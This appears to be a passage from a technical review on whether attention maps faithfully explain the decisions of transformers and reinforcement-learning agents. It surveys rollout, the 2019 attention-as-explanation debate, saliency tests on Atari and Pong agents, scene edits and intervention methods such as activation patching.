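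Rollout assumes, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) puts it, that the identities of the input tokens "are linearly combined through the layers based on the attention weights". This leaves out a good deal:

- **Value vectors.** Rollout counts a sink's weight in full. If every entity gives 0.78 of its weight to a sink in each of five layers, and the sink attends only to itself, rollout attributes 92% of every other final vector to the sink, even if its value vector is zero.
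- **Selection.** B's vector may contain A's colour and position, but a later head may take only the part that came from B. Rollout still credits A.
- **Differences between heads.** After averaging, a path can combine a link from one head with a link from another, even if the second head does not use what the first one provided.
- **Feed-forward layers.** They can strengthen or erase what attention gathered.
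- **The action.** Rollout produces the same map for "move left" and "move right". The successor method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* uses gradients to produce a separate map for each possible output.

For these reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention weights combine across layers, not of how the network's vectors change. In an agent, rollout is a good way to find indirect links to test, but its percentages do not measure how much the action depends on each object.

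Mixing can also move information to unexpected places. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a picture. They blocked random sets of image patches and used a linear regression to estimate how much each patch contributed to the answer. Only some of the object's patches mattered, along with a few background patches, perhaps because the image encoder had stored information about the whole picture in those background patches. In one model, the correlation between a patch's attention weight and its contribution was 0.70, but many patches with large weights contributed little. They applied the same method to heads and found no significant correlation between a head's importance and its total attention to the image.

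### Routes that bypass attention

Attention weights appear in only one part of a transformer layer. Gu and colleagues write out the layer of a typical language model, and with H for the vectors before the layer and O for the attention output it reads:

new H = H + O + FFN(LN(H + O))

LN is layer normalization, and FFN is the feed-forward layer, a small MLP that processes each entity separately. The first term is the residual connection.

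Pooling can carry the vector that this connection preserves directly to the action. The agent of Derstroff and colleagues averages the final vectors of all objects, so in a scene with ten objects, each supplies a tenth of the summary regardless of the attention maps. Max-pooling in Box-World provides a similar route. The Deep Sets policies of Zhou and colleagues handled most of their robot tasks through such a route alone. An agent can therefore retreat from an enemy whose column is nearly zero in every map. It needs attention only if the right response depends on combining information about the enemy with information about something else, and even then a network after pooling can do some of the combining.

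The feed-forward layer can also make a small weight decisive. Suppose one of its units computes max(0, 50x − 3), where x is the strength of some feature in the entity's vector. If a weakly attended object raises x from 0 to 0.08, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1, and a later layer may use this to switch the agent from attack to defence. Ranking contributions by length would put this object near the bottom.

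An attention map may not show which remembered objects an agent is using. When a StarCraft marine in the study by Jeon and colleagues attends to a memory entity, it may be retrieving information about an enemy it saw a few steps earlier. The current map shows only the link to the memory, so tracing that link to the enemy requires the maps from the steps when the agent stored it. If an agent keeps its memory in a recurrent network after the pooling step, a remembered object might not appear in any current map. The Generals.io agent receives some of its memory as input, because a patch's vector includes a mark for a general the agent has already seen there.

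Information from outside the instruction probably also explains why π0.5 ignored the second bowl. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which bowl the robot was fetching from the policy's image features, computed with an empty instruction. At the start, the classifier could not predict the bowl because the scenes were identical. After ten steps it was right every time, since the arm was already moving towards one of the bowls. Each training demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. Li and colleagues proved that, once the arm's position reveals the task, a policy that ignores the instruction fits these data just as well as one that uses it.

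*VLA Knows Its Limits* offers the related explanation that the image vectors already contain most of the instruction's meaning, so attention to the words is largely unnecessary. That may describe how the instruction reaches the actions, but it does not explain why the instruction's effect disappears as the arm moves, which is due to the arm's position.

Two further results support the explanation by Li and colleagues. When the instruction switched to the other bowl after the first few steps, π0.5 followed the switch 1.2% of the time, and artificially increasing the attention to the new instruction raised this to only 5.0% at most. On another set of tasks, Li and colleagues changed the instruction after 40 steps. π0.5 followed the new instruction in 7 of 48 trials when it named a different object. It did so in all 16 trials when only the destination changed, because the arm's position did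 not yet reveal where the object would go.

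## Can the map change while the decision stays the same?

Raising π0.5's attention to a new instruction hardly changed where the robot's arm went. Researchers studying text classifiers had met similar results in 2019, which started a dispute over whether attention weights explain decisions at all. The sceptical argument goes like this:

1. If the attention weights are the reason for a decision, very different weights would have led to a different decision.
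2. Very different weights often lead to the same decision.
3. In those cases, the observed weights are not the reason for the decision.

Premise 1 fails when a decision has several sufficient reasons. An agent that sees two strong enemies might retreat whichever one it attends to. Whether premise 2 is true depends on which alternative attention weights one allows.

### Swapping the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. In most of these, a recurrent encoder reads the text and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using one row of weights per text, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

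They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word (the gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is removed. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. With the recurrent encoder, the average τ between weights and gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across tasks. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the recurrent encoder mixes information between words before the attention layer.

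It is less clear how much agreement to expect. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the ground truth, and *Order in the Court* (2021) found that importance measures often disagree with one another too.

Next, they changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the network gave a large weight to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. For each text, they also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output probabilities by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical rows of weights and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for rows with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. An exception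 was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, perhaps because a few words there are decisive.

Such weights are easy to find because many sets of weights give the same prediction. When the output is a single number, the final layer in effect gives each word a score sₜ, and the prediction depends only on Σ αₜsₜ, where αₜ is the word's attention weight. If three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 2, though they fall on entirely different words. The film reviews average 179 words. Keeping the prediction fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes only two equations, so the weights for a review of that length can vary in 177 independent directions.

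In an earlier version of the paper, Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the output. They dropped this claim from the published version, which concludes more modestly that the weights do not provide a unique explanation. That conclusion seems right, but it is much weaker than the title.

### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether large weights mark the vectors that matter most to the layers after attention. They set a classifier's largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a randomly chosen weight. In one type of network, which attends to the sentences of a document, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84–90% of documents. In another 8–12%, only removing the largest weight changed it. The largest weight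 was usually more important than a random one, but it rarely determined the prediction alone. One would expect a single weight to have so little effect if, for example, several sentences of a question about sports each reveal the topic.

They then removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. A ranking that identifies the important vectors should need few removals. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. With a recurrent encoder, the class often changed only after they had removed a large share of the words. Without an encoder, it changed much sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

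### Weights the network could have produced

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network computes its attention weights from the text, using components trained together with the rest of the network, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those components and chosen new weights separately for each text, so there was no guarantee that one trained network would produce them all.

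They therefore trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network and b the original. TVD is the difference between their output probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the new network gains from attending differently. They also trained networks with uniform attention. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

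| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Attention trained to differ | JSD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

A JSD of 0.41 is equivalent to moving 59% of the weight to entirely different words and leaving the rest alone. So despite the objection, a weaker form of premise 2 still holds: a network can learn quite different attention and still make nearly the same predictions. When the difference increased to a JSD of 0.65, the diabetes score fell to 0.690.

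Wiegreffe and Pinter also used attention weights from the original and altered networks to guide a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. They take this as evidence that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words. That's a fair inference, but the experiment tests whether the weights help another network. The altered network's encoder may have moved information onto the words that network attends to, in which case its weights would suit only that network.

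They also reply that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Whether this is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. Arrows from keys to matching locks in Box-World are highly plausible because a person would solve the puzzle that way, but that isn't evidence that the agent's next move depends on them.

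Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging faithfulness by comparing explanations with correct answers provided by humans, since a faithful explanation of a mistake should look wrong. The same caution applies to scoring an attention head against the true state of a game, as in the test with the hidden general in Generals.io.

Jacovi and Goldberg question an assumption behind Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. If the second network reached its predictions through different reasoning, its different attention map might describe that reasoning correctly, and the original map could still be faithful to the original network. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

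Recent work has mostly moved in this direction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that inspecting attention without intervening cannot establish causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts importance scores as faithful if they predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered states. The second condition addresses much the same problem as Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to swapped weights, but it is hard to meet because few agents train with altered attention.

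Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied this question in transformer language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which raised the attention on these tokens by 16–24%. This had no clear effect on the behaviour of two models, seemed to harm a third, and on a fourth had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than through how much attention they receive.

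The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The shift of 16–24% is small compared with the 2019 swaps. It was confirmed only for words five tokens away, while effects on behaviour were tested at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The change was also applied to all heads at once, so helpful effects in some heads could have cancelled harmful effects in others.

An intervention can also do the reverse, changing the decision while leaving the map almost unchanged. *STAR* (2026) edits the internal vectors of a robot policy to steer its actions. With the same input, the attention maps from actions to the image looked much alike with and without the edit, and the share of image attention on the task's object changed little. Someone monitoring the robot through these maps could miss the intervention. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which builds extra structure into a language model's attention,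 therefore measures changes in attention and changes in output separately.

### What carries over to agents

The 2019 criticism applies to claims about why an agent acts, and much less to claims about which objects a head links. If a head directs each key's attention to the matching lock in thousands of levels, replacing those attention weights with others doesn't change the fact that the head produced that pattern.

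Serrano and Smith's numbers do not apply to relational agents, because the two did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, in which every entity attends to every other. Relational agents use both. With many heads and layers, plus residual connections, changing one row of attention weights may matter even less than it did in the text classifiers. But an agent often has more outputs to preserve, such as the Generals.io agent's move probabilities for every cell of the game map.

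How freely the attention weights can move also depends on the number of entities. If a head's value vectors have d components and there are N entities, a row of weights can move in at least N − 1 − d independent directions without changing the head's output. With 100 grid cells and value vectors of 16 numbers, that is 83 directions. With the eight entities of a StarCraft marine and vectors of the same length, there are usually none, so any change in the row changes the head's output. Later layers may still produce the same decision.

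The encoder results suggest that agents' attention maps are most trustworthy in the first layer, when the input is a list of separate objects. Attention there resembles that of the classifiers without an encoder, whose weights were decent guides to importance. In later layers, after information from different entities has mixed, attention is closer to that of the classifiers with recurrent encoders.

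"The same decision" also needs a stricter meaning for an agent. A change of 0.01 in the output probabilities hardly matters for one film review. If it occurs at each of 200 steps, the agent has an 87% chance of taking a different action at least once, even if the random draws for the two versions are matched as closely as possible. One different action can lead to a state the agent would otherwise never have reached. A swap test on an agent should therefore both compare action probabilities on recorded states and play whole episodes with the altered weights.

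The uniform baseline is the easiest test to apply to relational agents. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if uniform attention does as well as learned attention on a task, that task is poorly suited to debating whether attention explains a model's decisions. That standard would exclude two of Iqbal and Sha's three multi-agent tasks.

### Sharper maps in Atari games

Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues ran the closest test on agents, in a project they completed at an AI Safety Camp in May 2019. They rebuilt an Atari agent whose attention assigns one weight to each position of a processed image. This agent has a single map for the whole scene rather than a row for each entity, so it is not relational. They added λ times the entropy of this map to the training loss, which encourages the agent to concentrate its attention on a few positions.

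With λ = 0.0005, the maps became visibly sharper, with a few prominent peaks, and scores did not noticeably drop in five of six games. In the sixth, BeamRider, no version learned to play well within the 10 million frames of training, so that game provides little evidence either way.

A sharp map can therefore be a product of the training loss, so its sharpness alone is not evidence that the game requires the agent to focus on a few objects. But the penalized agents were trained separately and may make different decisions even with equal scores, perhaps because they really do use fewer parts of the screen. Comparing the action probabilities of penalized and unpenalized agents on the same frames would help show whether their decisions differ, with the difference between two unpenalized agents as a baseline.

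The network could also sharpen its map without discarding much information. In this design, the layer after attention has separate parameters for each position. If the penalty lowers a position's weight from 0.1 to 0.001, that layer can multiply the position's features by 100 and recover the same signal. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025), which shapes a language model's attention with a different penalty, claims that doing so leaves "no gap between explanation and mechanism". The Atari example shows why such a claim needs testing, because a penalty on the attention weights doesn't control what later layers do with the result.

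In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) changed the architecture instead of the loss. One design produced coarse maps and another produced crisp ones. They also compared the maps with recordings of where human players looked. Their gaze score is the map's average value at those points, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean, so 0 means no relation.

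| Game | Score without attention | Score, coarse maps | Score, crisp maps | Gaze, coarse maps | Gaze, crisp maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Ms Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 1.66 | −0.23 |

The agents with crisp maps scored lower than those with coarse maps in every game, and their maps matched human gaze better in only two of the five. Crispness may not have caused the lower scores, because the crisp design also adds up the features from all positions, which loses information about where things are. The coarse design also scored lower in every game when it added up features this way. A match with human gaze is evidence only that a map is plausible, since an agent may play well by using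 parts of the image that people don't look at.

### Do maps agree across training runs?

If retraining the same network from a different random seed produces a different map, the map reflects that training run more than the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter checked this by training their classifier with eight seeds. The attention weights were surprisingly stable for the sentiment of sentences but varied a lot from seed to seed for hospital notes without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found very different weights for those same notes, which is less striking given that ordinary retraining changes them too.

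The evidence for agents is much thinner. The *Free-Lunch Saliency* study trained five agents per design, and its gaze scores for Breakout are 1.39 ± 0.55 with crisp maps and 0.51 ± 0.06 with coarse ones. If the ± is the spread over the five agents, which the paper does not specify, the crisp maps varied far more between runs. Neither Atari study reports a direct comparison of two agents' maps. Clift and colleagues looked at four Box-World agents and saw similar patterns, but in different heads.

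A direct test would run several trained agents on the same recorded states, label the rows and columns of their attention maps by object, and compute the JSD between the agents' matching rows. The researcher first has to pair the heads that have the same function in different agents, using different episodes for the pairing and the comparison, because choosing the closest matches inflates agreement on the episodes used to choose them.

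## Changing the scene to test a reading

Matching maps from several training runs would suggest that the task shapes the maps, but would not show which feature of the scene a head responds to. In the StarCraft episodes of Jeon and colleagues, marines attended to a weak ally that may also have been the closest to the fighting. Recording more battles helps only if the two features occur separately often enough. An experimenter who controls the simulator can change one feature and keep the other fixed.

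### From a map to a prediction

The claim that marines attend to a weak ally in order to protect it can be disproved once it names an object, a property and a change in behaviour. The object is the ally, and the property is its health. The behaviour is harder to specify because "protect" could mean many things. Suppose it means shooting at the enemy attacking the ally.

The test starts from a recorded state in which marine 1 has two living allies, one with 10 health points and one with 40, each under attack by a different enemy. The experimenter swaps the two health values and leaves every unit in place. If the claim is right, marine 1's attention moves to the other ally, and marine 1 becomes more likely to shoot at that ally's attacker. If the head instead tracks closeness to the fighting, its attention weights would stay the same. The network's memory entities may still hold the old health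 values, so the experimenter should swap the values in the preceding steps too.

The edit also has to change what the agent observes. Moving the opponent's hidden general in Generals.io changes nothing the agent sees on that turn, so no head could respond to it. To test whether the head that Straka and colleagues found infers the general's position, one would have to change the evidence, such as where the first enemy unit appears.

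### Four possible outcomes

| Attention follows the edit | Action follows the edit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reading survives, but the head may not be what drives the action |
| Yes | No | The head tracks the object, but the action does not depend on it in these states |
| No | Yes | The agent uses the object in a way the map does not show |
| No | No | The reading is wrong for these states, or the edit was too small |

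Editing the scene can affect everything the network computes from it. If changing an ally's health changes both an attention head's weights and the agent's action, the head may be influencing the action, or both may be responding to the ally's health separately. Distinguishing these two cases requires an intervention inside the network, such as activation patching.

If the attention changes with the scene but the action does not, marine 1 may have another sufficient reason for that action, such as an enemy that is nearly dead. The test should therefore use states in which the action would change if the claim were true.

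The result is easy to misread when the exchange changes the agent's action but not its attention map. Marine 1 may give each ally a weight of 0.3 both before and after the exchange, while the value vectors carry the new health values to later layers. In that case, the agent has used the links shown in the map even though the map did not change.

If neither follows, the reading is probably wrong, provided the edit was large enough to matter. Swapping health values of 39 and 40, for example, would prove little because they are nearly the same.

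### Saliency claims about Atari agents

The best-known tests of this kind concern saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affect a network's output. Gradient maps (also called Jacobian maps) use the output's sensitivity to each pixel. Perturbation maps blur one region at a time and record how much the output changes, and object maps do the same by masking whole objects. These methods work even on networks without attention. Attention weights, by contrast, come from the middle of a network and are computed without using its output. This difference is easy to miss because the terms overlap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attention as one of three ways to make saliency maps and notes that saliency maps are also called "attention maps".

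Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers for *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to see how researchers use such maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers treated the highlighted area as what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims were accompanied by a further experiment. Nine claims rested on attention-based maps, including four from the *Free-Lunch Saliency* study, and none of the nine was tested this way.

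Some of the claims are hard to falsify. One paper reported that an agent playing Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would count against this interpretation. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They put three claims into this form and tested them on convolutional agents by editing the game's internal state.

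The first claim was that Breakout agents aim at tunnels, which are gaps in the brick wall through which the ball can reach the top rows. Saliency was high around one such tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the brick pattern sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. Saliency on the tunnel became weaker when it moved left and stronger when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern, so saliency depended on where the tunnel was. They conclude that the aiming claim does not hold for all tunnels. This goes beyond the experiment, because they measured the saliency map and not where the agent sent the ball, and an agent could aim at a tunnel on the left even if the map there is faint.

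The other two claims concern Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent uses the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the display's saliency over time stayed close to the original. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

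Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency does not determine behaviour. But the results support the original claim better than that suggests. An agent that relies on the score should keep reading it whatever number it shows, and should play worse when the number is wrong. Both happened, although unusual numbers might also disrupt a network that doesn't use the score as a guide.

The last claim was that the agent identifies nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player looked more salient. If so, saliency should be negatively correlated with distance. With object maps, the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 in recorded play, and from −0.06 to 0.04 when the experimenters moved the enemies. With perturbation maps, all five correlations in recorded play were between −0.32 and −0.19, consistent with the claim, but they ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 when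 the experimenters moved the enemies. Something else that varies with distance in normal play probably produced the recorded pattern.

The same problem with the inference applies to attention heads, although none of these numbers do. People see a bright patch in an attention map and draw a conclusion about what the agent has learned, just as they do with saliency maps. They have less evidence for that conclusion, because a saliency map at least measures an effect on the output.

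### Swapping two names while the picture stays the same

An edit can change the instruction instead of the scene. In *Vision-TL-Action*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans movements for a simulated Panda robot arm from camera images and a task graph. The graph states conditions such as reaching one object by a certain time and avoiding another throughout. Each condition refers to its object by an identity number, without coordinates, and has real attention weights over patches of the images.

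During training, a "grounding" term in the loss rewards each condition for putting attention mass on the patches where its object lies:

grounding loss = −log(attention mass on the object's patches), averaged over conditions

To test the result, Liu and colleagues swapped two identity numbers in the graph, left every pixel unchanged, and measured how far the attention moved towards the newly named object. They call this movement the preference shift.

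| Panda task | Without grounding | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Named object gets more attention than its competitors | 0.231 | 0.341 |
| At least one of the five most attended patches is on the named object | 0.487 | 0.978 |
| Preference shift after the swap | 0.019 | 0.317 |

The rise in the top-five hit rate is the least surprising result, because the loss rewards nearly the same thing. A model could also score well on this measure by attending to every object. In about two thirds of cases, some other object got at least as much attention as the named one. The preference shift is harder to achieve that way, because attention spread equally over all objects would not change when two names are swapped.

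The average shift is still modest. Liu and colleagues illustrate a Panda example with a shift of 1.987, more than six times the average, so a reader who saw only that picture would greatly overestimate the typical shift. They also show a failure with a shift of 0.014, in which attention to the objects is much the same under several conditions.

The swap test measures attention, not action. The measure of action is generous, since a task counts as solved if at least one of 1,024 sampled trajectories satisfies all its conditions. In a comparison with a single random seed, adding only the grounding loss raised success from 60.9% to 62.5%, or two more tasks out of 128. In one example from a second setting, a simulated maze, attention clearly followed the swap but none of the sampled trajectories solved the task.

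The missing test would generate trajectories for the swapped graph and count how many go to the newly named object and how many to the old one. Liu and colleagues come closest, with a model in which each object identity had its own colour. Shuffling the identities in the graph lowered success on the Panda task from 65.9% to 46.4%. The arm may have gone to the newly named objects, or the change may have disrupted the model. Shuffling the colours in the images instead gave 45.3%. Shuffling both in the same way makes identities and colours match again, so a model with a general rule for matching them should have recovered. Success was still only 46.6%, which suggests that the model had learned something more specific.

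### A second ball in Pong

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) compared attention with choices. They trained convolutional agents on three versions of Pong and called their measures ATOMs, short for attention-oriented metrics:

- With one ball, the agent gets +1 for scoring against the opponent and −1 for missing the ball.
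- With a distractor, a second ball bounces around in the same way but brings no reward.
- With two rewarded balls, the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle. The agent gets +1 for hitting it and −1 for missing it.

"Attention" here means relevance. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the network's output back to the pixels and gives each pixel a share, and ATOMs combine the shares for each object. Across 50 agents per version, those trained with a distractor gave more relevance to the rewarded ball but did not ignore the distractor. Those trained with two rewarded balls slightly favoured the second.

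To check this against behaviour, Beylier and colleagues ran 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, more than a paddle's length apart, so the agent could hit only one. The agents' choices matched the relevance. They mostly hit the ball that got more of it, and agents trained with a distractor still went for the useless ball some of the time.

This is good evidence that the relevance scores are related to what the agents do. But much of the agreement comes from comparing agents trained on different rewards, and the rewards could affect relevance and choices separately. A correlation among agents trained on the same version would be more convincing.

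As a control, they trained further agents with the balls' colours swapped and found the same pattern of relevance, so neither colour attracts relevance on its own. The control does not show how a trained agent tells the balls apart. The opponent's paddle always follows the first ball, so an agent could identify that ball as the one the opponent is tracking. Making the paddle follow the second ball during the choice trials would test this.

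The displayed scores provide a better example of a map that leads to a test. Agents with two rewarded balls gave more relevance to the scores than other agents did, so Beylier and colleagues repeated the choice trials with all 861 combinations of the two scores. Changing the scores affected which ball the agents hit. Agents in one group mostly hit the first ball until their own score came close to 40, just before the game ends, and then switched to the second. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent had more than 10 points. The relevance map correctly identified the scores as important, but the edits were needed to show how the agents used them.

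### Recoloured bricks and moving buttons

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to other tasks and tracked relevance throughout training. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their relevance on the bricks. For A2C and PPO, two other algorithms, the share was about 20%. The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

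Δr = (reward after the edit − original reward) / original reward

Δr came close to −1 during training for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning that these agents lost nearly all their reward, but it stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. This makes it unlikely that DQN agents lose reward whenever colours change.

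The algorithms differ in many ways besides their attention to bricks, but another experiment compared agents trained with the same algorithm. DQN stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. With a smaller buffer, DQN agents gave less relevance to the bricks and coped better with the new colour. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN.

The evidence from a third task is weaker. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and agents gave more relevance to the sense of their own joints and muscles than to vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorized where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to about 10 cm, and these agents gave more relevance to the buttons than the original agents had (p = 0.009). But the new agents also learned the task much less well, scoring −4.5 on average against the original agents' 76.4,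 and gradient maps did not clearly confirm the difference in relevance. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the original agents and check whether they still press where the buttons used to be.

### States the agent never met

A Breakout agent never sees recoloured bricks in training. If recolouring them lowers its performance, the agent may need the original colour, or the unfamiliar input may have disturbed the network. A drop after replacing attention weights with their average is ambiguous in the same way.

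The second effect can be large. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) started a trained Amidar agent on a board with one line segment already filled in. This put the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell about tenfold. They distinguish states that the agent reaches by following its own policy, states that only some other policy would reach, and states that no policy could reach from the normal start. The board with the filled segment belongs to the third group, as do many edited scenes.

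Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that saliency maps of trained Pong agents marked a sensible set of objects: the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. When they made the opponent invisible, the agents played no better than random ones. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%, so an agent can watch the paddle instead of the ball. The maps marked both, so they could not show which one the agents relied on. But an agent that does watch the ball might also fail when the opponent's paddle is missing, because it has never seen such a screen.

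An experiment in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) avoids most of this problem. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball did no better than random against one that tracks it only when the ball approaches. Both paddles and the ball were visible, and only the link between the opponent and the ball had changed. This makes it much more likely that such agents rely on the opponent. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had already concluded that a Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent, based on a saliency map that marked little besides the agent's own paddle, but did not test the claim.

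The safest edits produce scenes that the game could have generated. Box-World places its keys and boxes at random, so swapping two boxes gives an ordinary level. This edit can be tested on the same agent that produced the attention map, whereas the one-hot recoding of Zambaldi and colleagues required training a new agent. After the swap, the key's attention should move with its lock, and the player should walk to the lock's new position.

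It also helps to change one thing at a time. Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" edits, which alter more than the experimenter intended. Moving the player, for example, also changes its distance to every enemy. Changing an object's size can also mislead. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its relevance rose substantially even in an untrained network.

Witty and colleagues trained benchmark agents directly on the edited games. On boards with some segments already filled in, the benchmark agent earned 77% of the normal reward, so the edited game was still quite playable and the original agent's collapse was due to the agent itself. With some enemies removed, the benchmark agent earned only 14%, so a low reward there is much harder to interpret. Delfosse and colleagues have a similar check in Pong, where agents trained without access to the opponent's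 position could play with the opponent hidden.

One can also measure how unfamiliar an edited state is to the network. Witty and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's activations on edited states with those from training, and the agent did worst on the edits farthest from training. An attention study could therefore report results separately for edited states that are no farther from the training states than ordinary new states are.

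If the agent has not been trained yet, more varied experience helps. Taking 50 random actions at the start of each training episode nearly doubled the reward on the edited Amidar boards. But this produces a different agent, whose attention may also differ, so the researcher would have to record its attention maps again before testing any reading of them.

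## Cutting attention links: the chess network Leela

Editing a scene can change both a head's attention weights and the agent's action without the change in weights causing the change in action. To test for a causal link, researchers keep the scene fixed and change a value inside the network as it computes an action. Jenner and colleagues did this in Leela, changing as little as a single attention weight, and several later studies have extended their tests.

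### Ways to intervene

In the invented scene with a hand, a cube and a switch, the hand's scores are 2 with the cube and 0 with the switch and with itself. A researcher can stop the hand from gathering information from the cube in several ways, which leave different weights behind:

| Change | Cube | Switch | Hand | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Set the cube's weight to zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
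| Mask the cube's score before the softmax | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Remove the whole head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The second row sums to 0.21 because each 0.11 is really about 0.107.)

Zeroing the weight removes one contribution and leaves the others unchanged. But softmax rows always sum to 1, so no row summed to 0.21 during training. If the value vectors share a large component, zeroing also removes most of that component. The action may then change because the shared component is missing, rather than because information about the cube no longer reaches the hand.

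Masking keeps the sum at 1, but it multiplies the contributions of the switch and the hand by 4.7. If the agent then acts differently, the extra information about the switch could be the reason. An effect is therefore more convincing if it appears with both methods. Setting the cube's score to 0 instead of masking it would give each of the three entities a weight of 0.33, so the link would remain.

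Removing a head sets its output to zero for every entity. This tests whether the agent relies on the head at all, but it does not show which link matters.

Activation patching replaces an internal value instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on the original input and on a slightly altered one that calls for a different action, and saves the internal values from the altered run. The researcher then reruns the original input with one saved value swapped in, such as the cube's vector after the third layer. If the output changes, the network uses information in that value that differs between the two inputs.

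Patching at least uses a value that the network produced itself, but it cannot detect the effect of anything the two inputs share. If the inputs differ only in whether the switch is flipped, patching the cube's vector in an early layer will have very little effect, however much the agent relies on the cube's position.

### Puzzles that call for looking ahead

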